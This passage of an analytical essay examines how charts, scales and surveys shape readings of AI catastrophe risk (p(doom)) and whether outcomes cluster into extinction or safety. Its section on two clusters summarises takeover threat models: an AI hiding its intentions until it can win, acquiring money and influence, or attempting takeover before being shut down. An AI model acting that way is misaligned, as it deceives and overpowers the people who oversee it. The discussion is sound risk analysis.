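A severity distribution may fall steadily as the death toll rises, with no second peak. If it is split at a threshold with 10% of the probability beyond it, the chart has two bars, of 90% and 10%. A forecaster who expects either extinction or no deaths could produce the same chart.

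Using more categories helps, but categories of unequal width can create false peaks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the 2023 survey, in which some questions offered five answers: below 10%, 10–40%, 40–60%, 60–90% and above 90%. If respondents' real probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the five categories would contain 10%, 30%, 20%, 30% and 10% of respondents. A bar chart of those shares would have two peaks even though the underlying distribution is flat. Dividing each bar's height by the width of its category removes the peaks.

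The same correction changes the survey's actual results. One question asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. The shares of respondents, from lowest category to highest, were 26%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The 10–40% category has the tallest bar, but answers are more than twice as dense per percentage point below 10%.

Severity bands have this problem too. The imaginary forecaster in the table near the start gives the five bands 70%, 15%, 6%, 4% and 5%, so the bars fall and then rise slightly at extinction. Merging the two bands between 10% and 100% gives 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which removes the rise without any change in the forecaster's beliefs.

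### Changing the scale

Peaks can also appear or vanish when the same beliefs move to a different scale. Statisticians often express a probability p as log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 for 50%, about −2.2 for 10%, and about −4.6 for 1%. Suppose someone's uncertainty about the right p(doom) follows a normal distribution in log-odds, with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². On that scale it has one peak, at 50%.

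Converting it back to percentages squeezes the ends. The step from 0 to 1 in log-odds covers 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%, while the step from 4 to 5 covers only about one, from 98.2% to 99.3%. Probability that was thinly spread in log-odds therefore becomes dense near 0% and 100%. The density on the percentage scale is

f(p) = exp(−L² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π) × p(1 − p)),

and its peaks and dips lie where

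tanh(L/2) = L/σ².

One solution is always L = 0, or 50%. Near that point, the left side has a slope of 1/2 and the right side has a slope of 1/σ². If the variance is 2 or less, the two sides meet nowhere else, and 50% is the only peak. If the variance is more than 2, they also meet above and below 50%, which becomes the bottom of a dip.

With a variance of 4, the peaks are at about 2% and 98%, and each is almost twice as high as the curve at 50%. This chart and the log-odds chart show the same probability for every range, such as 42% for the range from 25% to 75%. But a reader of this chart might think the forecaster expects to end up nearly certain of either doom or safety, while a reader of the log-odds chart would think the forecaster leans towards 50%.

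This effect is easiest to produce when someone's uncertainty centres on 50%. If it centres on 5%, the variance has to exceed about 6.4 before a second peak appears.

The distribution of answers AI researchers gave in 2023 also changes shape with the axis. Kauk reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the question with no deadline. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. On an ordinary axis, the chart has a tall peak near zero and a long tail, because half the answers fall within the first 5 points and the other half are spread over the remaining 95. The lower half is therefore 19 times as dense on average.

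On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, the part below the median takes up 57% of the length. This spreads out the answers near zero, so the researchers seem to disagree across several orders of magnitude. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so Kauk draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom. At least one researcher in twenty answered zero or something that rounds to it, so these answers form a clump. Its distance from the other answers depends on where the axis starts. Starting the axis at 0.001% would move the clump two orders of magnitude further away.

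Small answers may also be less exact than a logarithmic axis makes them look. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something more like 0.01%. Correcting such an answer would move it about a twentieth of the length of a linear axis from 0 to 100%, but nearly three powers of ten on a logarithmic one.

Expected losses are proportional to probability, so an ordinary axis is more useful for seeing how much each answer would add to an average. A logarithmic axis is better for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, but neither axis shows how many camps there are.

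### A limit on the death toll

AI cannot kill more people than there are, and this limit can put a spike at extinction even if nothing about extinction is special. Suppose an AI disaster kills at least 1 million people, and that beyond this the death toll follows a power law with a tail index of 0.25:

P(X ≥ x) = (1 million / x)^0.25.

Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the probability of reaching x by about 0.56. The formula gives tolls above 8 billion a probability of (1/8,000)^0.25, or 10.6%, and all of that probability goes to exactly 8 billion deaths.

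| Deaths, given a disaster that kills at least 1 million | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million to under 8 million | 40.5% |
| 8 million to under 80 million | 26.0% |
| 80 million to under 800 million | 14.6% |
| 800 million to under 8 billion | 8.2% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 10.6% |

The model has only one process, which works the same way for the last billion deaths as for the first million. But someone who saw only the table would probably guess that the forecaster had a particular route to extinction in mind, such as an AI that hunts down survivors.

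The size of the spike depends heavily on the tail index. An index of 0.25 is extreme, because without the limit the expected death toll would be infinite. With an index of 0.5, the probability of extinction is 1.1%, less than the 2.4% for the band just below it. With 1.15, the value used earlier to illustrate Taleb's argument, it is about 1 in 31,000. The extinction bar is taller than the bar for the tenfold band below it only if the index is under about 0.30.

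It is also doubtful that one formula would hold all the way to the last person, since scattered survivors might be much harder to kill than people in cities. The calculation proves that a spike at extinction can arise without a separate cause, but not that any real forecaster's spike arises this way. A forecaster can easily settle that by explaining where the number came from.

### Pooling people who disagree

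Combining two groups that each have one peak can produce a distribution with two peaks. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and contribute equal shares, the mixture has two peaks when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. When the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip. Groups of unequal size need to be further apart, by about 3.3 standard deviations for a 90/10 split.

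The number of peaks in a sample can depend on its source. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a question adapted from the researcher survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date.

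The researchers' answers are far from normally distributed because so many are close to zero. A histogram combining them with the audience's answers could well have one peak there and another around 50%, and those peaks would come from the choice to combine these particular groups. The two means are 34 percentage points apart, and the researchers' standard deviation is 23. If both groups were normal with that standard deviation, the gap would be only 1.5 standard deviations, too little for an equal mixture to have two peaks.

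Averaging severity distributions can have the same effect. If the forecasters who expect about 10 million deaths are averaged with those who expect about 1 billion, the result has two peaks with nothing between them, although none of these forecasters believes that AI outcomes fall into two clusters. If one person were instead torn between the two forecasts, the average would be that person's own severity distribution, and both peaks would reflect what they believe.

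### Do AI experts form two camps?

Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI experts cluster into two world views. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

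Field then looked for pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

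The correlations are good evidence that these beliefs go together, but they don't establish that people fall into two groups. Tall people tend to be heavier, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. If concern about AI varied smoothly, with most experts in the middle, the same pairs of answers would still be correlated. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

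Some of Field's results fit a continuum at least as well as two clusters. Responses to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a mean of 3.13 and a standard deviation of 1.19. If half the experts had strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2, and an even spread over the five options would have given 1.41. All nine statements had standard deviations below 1.41. This doesn't rule out two milder camps, with peaks at "agree" and "disagree".

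The camps must also overlap. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, which Field counts as a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which Field counts as an "agent" belief. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

Pooling respondents from different groups may also explain part of the pattern. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

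Field acknowledges that the sample was small, the response rate was low, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The paper does not report p(doom) figures from these experts or a test for two peaks. Its most useful finding for interpreting p(doom) is probably that experts who disagree about risk also tend to disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Even a clean split in expert opinion would not show whether the outcomes themselves cluster.

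### The "Dissolving AI Risk" simulation

A different sort of chart comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. It uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe from out-of-control AI requires six things to happen in turn. The essay's author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk and asked for the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI and that the earlier steps have happened. The average answers were:

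- people have strong incentives to build and use AGI: 97.2%;
- aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive: 72.8%;
- nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, which would count as misuse instead: 62.5%;
- the AI gains the means to do a lot of damage: 85.1%;
- it goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity, permanently: 57.0%;
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe: 87.2%.

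Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, fairly close to the 23.2% that respondents gave on average when asked for the overall risk directly. But this product doesn't show how much respondents disagree about each step. The simulation therefore picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six numbers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

The results are heavily skewed. About 51% of the simulated risks are below 3%, and about 5% are at 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gives 1.6% as its best single estimate. It calculates that figure by averaging the simulated risks in log-odds and converting the result back to a probability.

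The skew arises because one low probability can reduce the product by more than any high one can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If four are at 60%, one is at 10% and one is at 100%, the result is only 1.3%.

It is less clear whose uncertainty the simulation describes, because each simulated risk combines answers from as many as six people and may match nobody's view. The method also assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others. Suppose one respondent gives 95% for every step and another gives 20%. Their overall risks are 74% and 0.006%, which average 37%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 3.6%, because most mixtures include at least one 20%.

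The real respondents were less consistent than that, but the effect is still visible. The ordinary average of the simulated risks is about 9.6%, and it rises to about 17% if each respondent's six answers stay together. The essay's author accepts that correlated answers are a serious weakness of the method, but thought the correlations in the survey were too small to overturn the conclusion. That seems fair for the general shape but less so for the averages.

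The curve is a distribution over probabilities. Every catastrophe in the model is the same event, so the curve contains no information about severity. Many simulated risks near zero and a few high ones therefore do not imply that AI will be either harmless or disastrous, with little in between.

Critics of the essay also objected that a one-off decision needs only the mean probability. Let Q be the unknown risk and D the loss if doom happens. The expected loss is

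E[Q × D] = E[Q] × D,

so the spread of Q drops out. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 34% should accept the same bets as someone who is sure it is 18%. The 1.6% is not a mean in this sense and is too low to use for betting. In the simulation itself, the 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

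This objection is correct about the headline figure, but part of the essay's practical advice still holds. The author wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and the value of that research depends heavily on the spread. Suppose doom would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that costs 10 would remove the risk. At a mean risk of 18%, the precaution is worth taking. If there were no spread around that 18%, the research would be worth nothing because it couldn't change the decision. But if the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 34%, and research could reveal which, people would skip the precaution in the low case, for an expected loss of 2, and take it in the high case, at a cost of 10. The average cost would fall from 10 to 6, so the research would be worth up to 4 units.

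The spread also matters when people face the same unknown risk more than once. If the risk in each of two periods is a known 18%, and surviving one period doesn't affect the next, the chance of surviving both is 67%. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% in both periods or 34% in both, the chance is 70%, because surviving the first period is evidence that the risk is low. Calculating a p(doom) for the century by multiplying each decade's average survival chance would therefore overstate the danger.

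## Whether AI outcomes really fall into two clusters

A chart with two peaks is weak evidence of two clusters, but some people expect them because of how they think advanced AI would behave. They reason that a superintelligence would have the power to decide humanity's fate, that its goals would either allow people to survive or not, and that the result would be permanent. If all three claims are right, nearly every future ends with either everyone dead or humanity safe.

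### The case for two clusters

The clearest statement of these premises is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity even though nobody can say exactly how, just as a beginner playing a top chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. In their account, an AI with internet access could earn money, pay or persuade people to work for it, and eventually build machines of its own.

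Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows what the resulting system wants. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy in them. An AI trained to be helpful could similarly end up wanting something that only looked like helpfulness during training. In their view, keeping people alive is rarely the best way to get such a thing. People also use land and energy and might build a rival superintelligence, so an AI would have reasons to kill them even if it didn't hate them.

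The book argues that this failure would be permanent because engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

The book predicts a single cluster, in which everyone dies, if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. A second cluster appears when someone is unsure about one step of the argument. For example, a person who accepts what the book says about power and permanence, but thinks developers have an even chance of getting the AI's goals right, should expect two clusters of equal size. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that governments will stop anyone from building superintelligence. That would avoid this catastrophe, but weaker AI systems could still do any amount of harm.

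### Power and slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise about power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. The last step is often slow. Factories took around forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

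They also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very intelligent system has little power if people don't put it in charge of anything important, and people are unlikely to do that before it has proved reliable in less important work. On this view, harm from AI would come from accidents, misuse, arms races and growing inequality, and could be almost any size.

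Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence wouldn't need people to adopt it, because it could take power that nobody had offered it. The slow adoption of electricity is weak evidence against this, since electricity couldn't act to spread itself. The chess comparison is also weak evidence for it, because chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, while an AI with a bank account would face governments with armies and would have to learn many things through slow experiments. A strong enough player can win with fewer pieces, so the outcome depends on how large the AI's advantage would be and how quickly it could use it. Rapid progress in AI capabilities makes a large advantage more plausible, but doesn't show how easily an AI could turn ability into control.

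Control can also be partial. AI systems might run most of an economy while people keep command of the army, or several AIs with different goals might share power with each other and with governments. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would pass through many such stages. Partial control is a good objection to the idea that people must be either fully in charge or powerless at any given time. But it may not change the final outcome, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become irreversible.

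Intermediate outcomes, in which people and AIs share control, could therefore be likely for some decades and unlikely later. Suppose people and AIs share power, and each decade that this continues brings a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct, a 10% chance that it becomes permanently safe, and an 80% chance that nothing is settled. The chance that nothing is settled after 30 years is 0.8³, or 51%. After 100 years it is only 11%, and the other 89% is split evenly between extinction and safety. A forecaster with these beliefs would think an intermediate situation most likely after 30 years, but would expect outcomes to fall mostly into two clusters after 100.

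### Goals that partly allow for people

AI outcomes fall into two clusters only if goals that would leave a tenth or a half of humanity alive are rare. Dividing goals into those that allow people to survive and those that don't doesn't show that such intermediate goals are rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a plausible reason to think AI outcomes fall into two clusters. If an AI wants as many resources as possible and doesn't care about people, it has no reason to leave any for them. The argument is weaker if the AI cares about people slightly. Sparing them might take very little of its resources, and it could have other reasons to do so, such as showing any other powerful AI it might meet that it is willing to cooperate. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% risk of an AI takeover, and half of that risk came from futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

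People who expect two clusters reply that those middle outcomes wouldn't last, because the powerful will eventually kill anyone powerless who is in their way. Human history is mixed evidence for this. People have wiped out many species that were in their way, but have also made some sacrifices to set aside land for other species.

An AI that cared slightly about people could leave many survivors or very few. It might leave everyone alone, or it might keep a thousand people in a shelter while it used the rest of the planet. The shelter outcome would involve almost as many deaths as extinction, but its future value could be very different if those thousand people were later able to repopulate the Earth. A takeover could also involve a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, even if the AI had no particular wish to kill them.

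### Disasters that people recover from

The premise about permanence is most plausible for an AI that is certain to win. A weaker AI might try to take over and fail. Companies replace their models often, so a model with goals its developers didn't intend might have only months before they shut it down. It could prefer a 5% chance of success to no chance. Its attempt might kill thousands or millions of people before humans stopped it, and civilisation could recover.

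Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to hide its intentions until it can win. That is reasonable if the AI can safely wait, or expects its successors to share its goals. An AI that expects a replacement with different goals has less reason to wait.

People could also cause a disaster without any AI seeking power, for example by using AI to design a pathogen. The death toll would depend on how the disease spread and how well governments responded, so it would not have to be close to either zero or eight billion.

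A limited disaster might make a larger one less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules, which would move probability from the worst outcomes to intermediate ones. But precautions designed after an attack by a weak AI might not work against a strong one, and their success against weak AI might convince governments that the problem was under control.

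The argument for two clusters applies best to what happens after a superintelligence has gained decisive power. Total deaths from AI this century would also include deaths from every accident, war and failed takeover before then, and those events could be of any size.

### How much futures with survivors differ

Even if death tolls fall into two clusters, the value of the future might not. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could survive and still miss out on most of what it might have achieved. In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the futures in which it survives are worth on average only 10% of the best feasible future. The expected loss from extinction is then 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. The expected loss from falling short after surviving is 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times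 as large.

One reason to expect such a low average is that a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together, possibly including how people treat digital minds, how they use the resources of space, and whether they have the right idea of what makes a life go well. A serious failure in any one would then remove most of the value. Suppose there are five such factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Their product averages about 3%, and only about one future in 1,300 is worth more than half as much as the best possible one. If extinction is worth 0, most futures with survivors are almost as bad, so outcomes form one large cluster near zero with a thin tail of much better futures.

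If the same five factors add up instead, their average is usually near 50%, and is below 10% in only about one future in 4,000. Extinction is then clearly separate from most futures with survivors, so there are two clusters. Multiplication seems more plausible if one group of beings vastly outnumbers the rest. If nearly everyone alive in the far future is a digital mind, for example, mistreating digital minds would ruin almost everything. Addition is more natural for someone who thinks happy human lives keep their value whatever happens elsewhere.

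Intermediate values are also possible under MacAskill's assumptions. If people with very different ideals divide up the resources of space, and only those with 30% of the resources use them well, the future might be worth about 30% as much as the best one. Someone who thinks that extra wealth and population soon stop adding much value would disagree with these assumptions and rate most comfortable futures about equally, so for them extinction and survival could form two clear clusters.

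### Five outcomes in the researcher survey

Surveys that cover several outcomes can show whether experts give much probability to middling ones. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will someday be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and reported the median probability for each of the same five effects.

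| Long-run effect on humanity | Academics, 2023 | Industry, 2023 | Researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 12.75% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 2% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. In both 2023 columns, the three middle levels make up about four fifths of the total, and "on balance good" has the highest figure. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, down from 14% in the 2022 survey, while the median was 5% both times.

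Medians can hide a large minority. If 40 of 100 researchers split their probability evenly between the two extremes and the other 60 all gave the same moderate answer, every median would match the moderate answer. The relevant figure is the share of individuals who put nearly all their probability on the extremes. Grace and colleagues chart 800 individual answers but don't report that share. However, the median for "on balance good" was at least 25% in every region, so at most about half of respondents can have put over 75% on the two extremes combined.

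Even fewer respondents could have expected two substantial clusters. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, only one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 25%. Anyone who split their probability evenly between flourishing and extinction must be in that tenth. The others could still expect two very unequal clusters, such as 95% flourishing and 5% extinction.

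In the survey, 64% of respondents also gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one. This shows that many researchers are very uncertain, but not that they expect two clusters. A respondent can give probability to both extremes with a clustered answer, such as 45%, 5%, 0%, 5% and 45%, or with one concentrated in the middle, such as 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%.

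The format of the question may have inflated the share given to the middle categories. When people divide 100% among a list of categories, they tend towards equal shares, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. An equal split among five levels gives each 20%, which was the median for "more or less neutral" in every group that Grace and colleagues report. The same effect can work in the other direction when a question asks for one probability, because there are then only two categories, the event and its absence.

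That might help to explain why the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had means of 14% to 19%. Respondents weren't told to assume for those questions that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have made their answers lower if anything. Some may have considered permanent disempowerment "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues point out that the medians were much closer, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or something similar.

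The paper doesn't clearly show whether people who have thought more about the subject expect more extreme outcomes, because two of its tables appear to conflict. One gives a median of 15% for an extremely good outcome among those who had thought more, so at least half of them must have answered 15% or higher. In the other, only 41% of people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" answered above 10%.

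Another limitation is that the labels are broad. "On balance bad" could mean slightly higher unemployment or a war that kills a billion people, as long as the respondent didn't consider it extremely bad. High probabilities for the middle levels therefore show that researchers think outcomes between the extremes are likely, but not that they expect disasters of intermediate size.

### The Delphi study

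*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, defined its levels of harm much more precisely. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100% among the five levels for each AI risk they knew about. The survey defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

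| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
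| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Under "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no extra measures against AI risks, the experts gave the highest average severity to the five risks below. The study reports that they put "substantial probability" on the middle range, meaning the substantial and severe levels. It gives no percentage for this in the text, but its other figures imply a minimum. Let m be the average severity on the five-point scale, c the probability of catastrophic harm, and q the probability of the middle range. The smallest q that fits a given average puts all of the middle probability at level 4 and everything below it at level 2, so

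m = 5c + 4q + 2(1 − c − q), which gives q = (m − 2 − 3c) / 2.

This assumes that the average severity is each level weighted by its probability.

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Middle range, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | about 42% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | about 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | about 46% |
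| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | about 50% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | about 53% |

For all five risks, the experts think harm in the middle range is at least about twice as likely as catastrophic harm. So they don't see almost no damage and catastrophe as the only two possibilities for AI by 2030.

The experts expected precautions to reduce moderate harm as well as catastrophes. In a second scenario, governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities falls by about 10 points to 12%, and the average severity of every risk falls by at least 0.36. The probability of catastrophic harm stays at 5% or more for every risk, so for false information it can fall by at most 7.8 percentage points. Even if all 7.8 points moved from catastrophic to negligible harm,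 average severity would fall by only 0.31, so the experts must have expected lower levels of harm to become less likely too.

None of this is strong evidence against the two clusters that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests. The study's middle range runs from one casualty or $1 million to a million deaths or $10 billion. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone can accept that AI will do damage on that scale first. They think it unlikely that millions or billions of people will die while many others survive, but the study gives those outcomes the same label as extinction. It also gives that label to a loss of $100 billion that kills nobody, about a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output.

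The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after learning that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave centralisation of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm might not have been thinking about deaths.

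Partition dependence may also have affected these results. An expert with no idea what to expect who put 20% on each level would report a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the average for the two highest risks. This can't explain all the results, since some risks had averages below 10%, but it is a reason not to take 21.5% too literally. The experts disagreed most about the extremes. In a summary of comments on misaligned AI, some experts considered a disaster unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought it implausible with current kinds of system. One warned that many smaller failures could add up to billions of dollars in losses. The study doesn't report how many experts held each view.

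### Small and large disasters in LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about two very different levels of harm in its ninth survey, held in May and June 2026. These were the experts' median answers for the period up to 2050.

| Event | Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | None specified | 62% |
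| AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Slow | 1% |
| The same catastrophe | Rapid | 5% |

Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the larger catastrophe by 2100, the median expert gave 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both figures are far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, though an AI that only matches the best humans would not be a superintelligence.

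It is tempting to treat the 62% and the 5% as two points on an exceedance curve, with 57 percentage points of probability between them. They don't belong on the same curve, for several reasons:

- The 62% covers deaths or financial damage, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. The probability of at least 50 deaths alone could be much lower.
- The 62% assumes no particular rate of AI progress, while the 1% and 5% each assume one.
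- The smaller threshold applies to a single event, but the larger one applies to deaths over five years, which could come from several connected events.

Using medians isn't a problem in itself. If the panel had given probabilities of exceeding several death tolls under the same conditions, the medians would form a proper falling curve, because a consistent person never thinks exceeding a higher toll is more likely than exceeding a lower one.

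Adding the Delphi results would make the curve go up. The median LEAP expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion. The figures don't contradict each other, because different people gave them and the Delphi study also counted harms to democracy, privacy and other things that LEAP's question left out.

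In the LEAP figures, the typical expert thinks a serious but limited AI disaster is much more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, which is higher than the experts' estimate, while the general public gave it 35%. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

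The figures can't show how probability is spread between the two thresholds, 50 deaths and about 800 million deaths. The larger is about 16 million times the smaller. Here are two invented forecasters who both give a 62% chance of at least 50 deaths and a 5% chance of at least 800 million.

| Deaths caused by AI by 2050 | Forecaster who expects clusters | Forecaster who expects a smooth decline |
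|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 38% | 38% |
| 50 to under 1 million | 57% | 48.2% |
| 1 million to under 800 million | 0% | 8.8% |
| 800 million to under 8 billion | 0% | 1.5% |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 5% | 3.5% |

One forecaster's smooth distribution follows a power law between the two thresholds and beyond, with a small rise at extinction only because the number of people who can die is limited. The other forecaster thinks AI will either kill fewer than a million people or kill everyone. They disagree about whether a disaster could kill 100 million people, but both would give the same answers to LEAP's two questions.

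For some lesser harms, LEAP does provide forecasts at more than one point on the same scale. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. Under the same condition, the median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Reported losses in 2025 were nearly $21 billion. Experts expect both harms to vary by degree, and a p(doom) figure would probably exclude both.

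## Comparing forecasters whose figures mean different things

Suppose forecaster D gives a 2% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and a 30% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity but leaves survivors. Forecaster E gives 8% and 4%. E has the higher p(doom) if doom means only extinction, but D has the higher one if doom also includes permanent disempowerment.

| What counts as doom | D's p(doom) | E's p(doom) |
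|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | 8% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 32% | 12% |

If extinction is the worse of the two outcomes, these are two points on each forecaster's exceedance curve, and the curves cross between them. When one forecaster's curve is never below another's, that forecaster is at least as worried at every threshold. When the curves cross, who is more worried depends on the threshold, so a single threshold can't give an overall ranking.

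Ranking forecasts by expected loss requires deciding how bad each outcome is. Let extinction be a loss of 1 and disempowerment a loss of w. D's expected loss is 0.02 + 0.30w and E's is 0.08 + 0.04w, so D's is larger when w is above 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. D's forecast is therefore gloomier than E's if disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, but less gloomy if it is a tenth as bad.

Whether the curves cross also depends on how the scale orders the outcomes. Someone who expects disempowerment to be cruel might consider it worse than extinction. For that person, the strictest threshold counts only disempowerment, which D puts at 30% and E at 4%. D's probability is then higher at both thresholds, so the curves no longer cross, even though neither forecast has changed.

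People often compare figures that have different thresholds. If D gives a figure for extinction (2%) and E gives one for either outcome (12%), E seems six times as worried. If they swap definitions, D's figure is 32% and E's is 8%, so D seems four times as worried.

Some mismatched comparisons still show who is more worried. If one person's probability for a stricter event is higher than another's for a looser one, and the period and conditions are the same, the first person is more worried at both thresholds, because loosening the threshold can only raise the first figure and tightening it can only lower the second. But if the higher figure is for the looser threshold, as in both comparisons of D and E, either person could be more worried.

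### Two thresholds in the 2022 tournament

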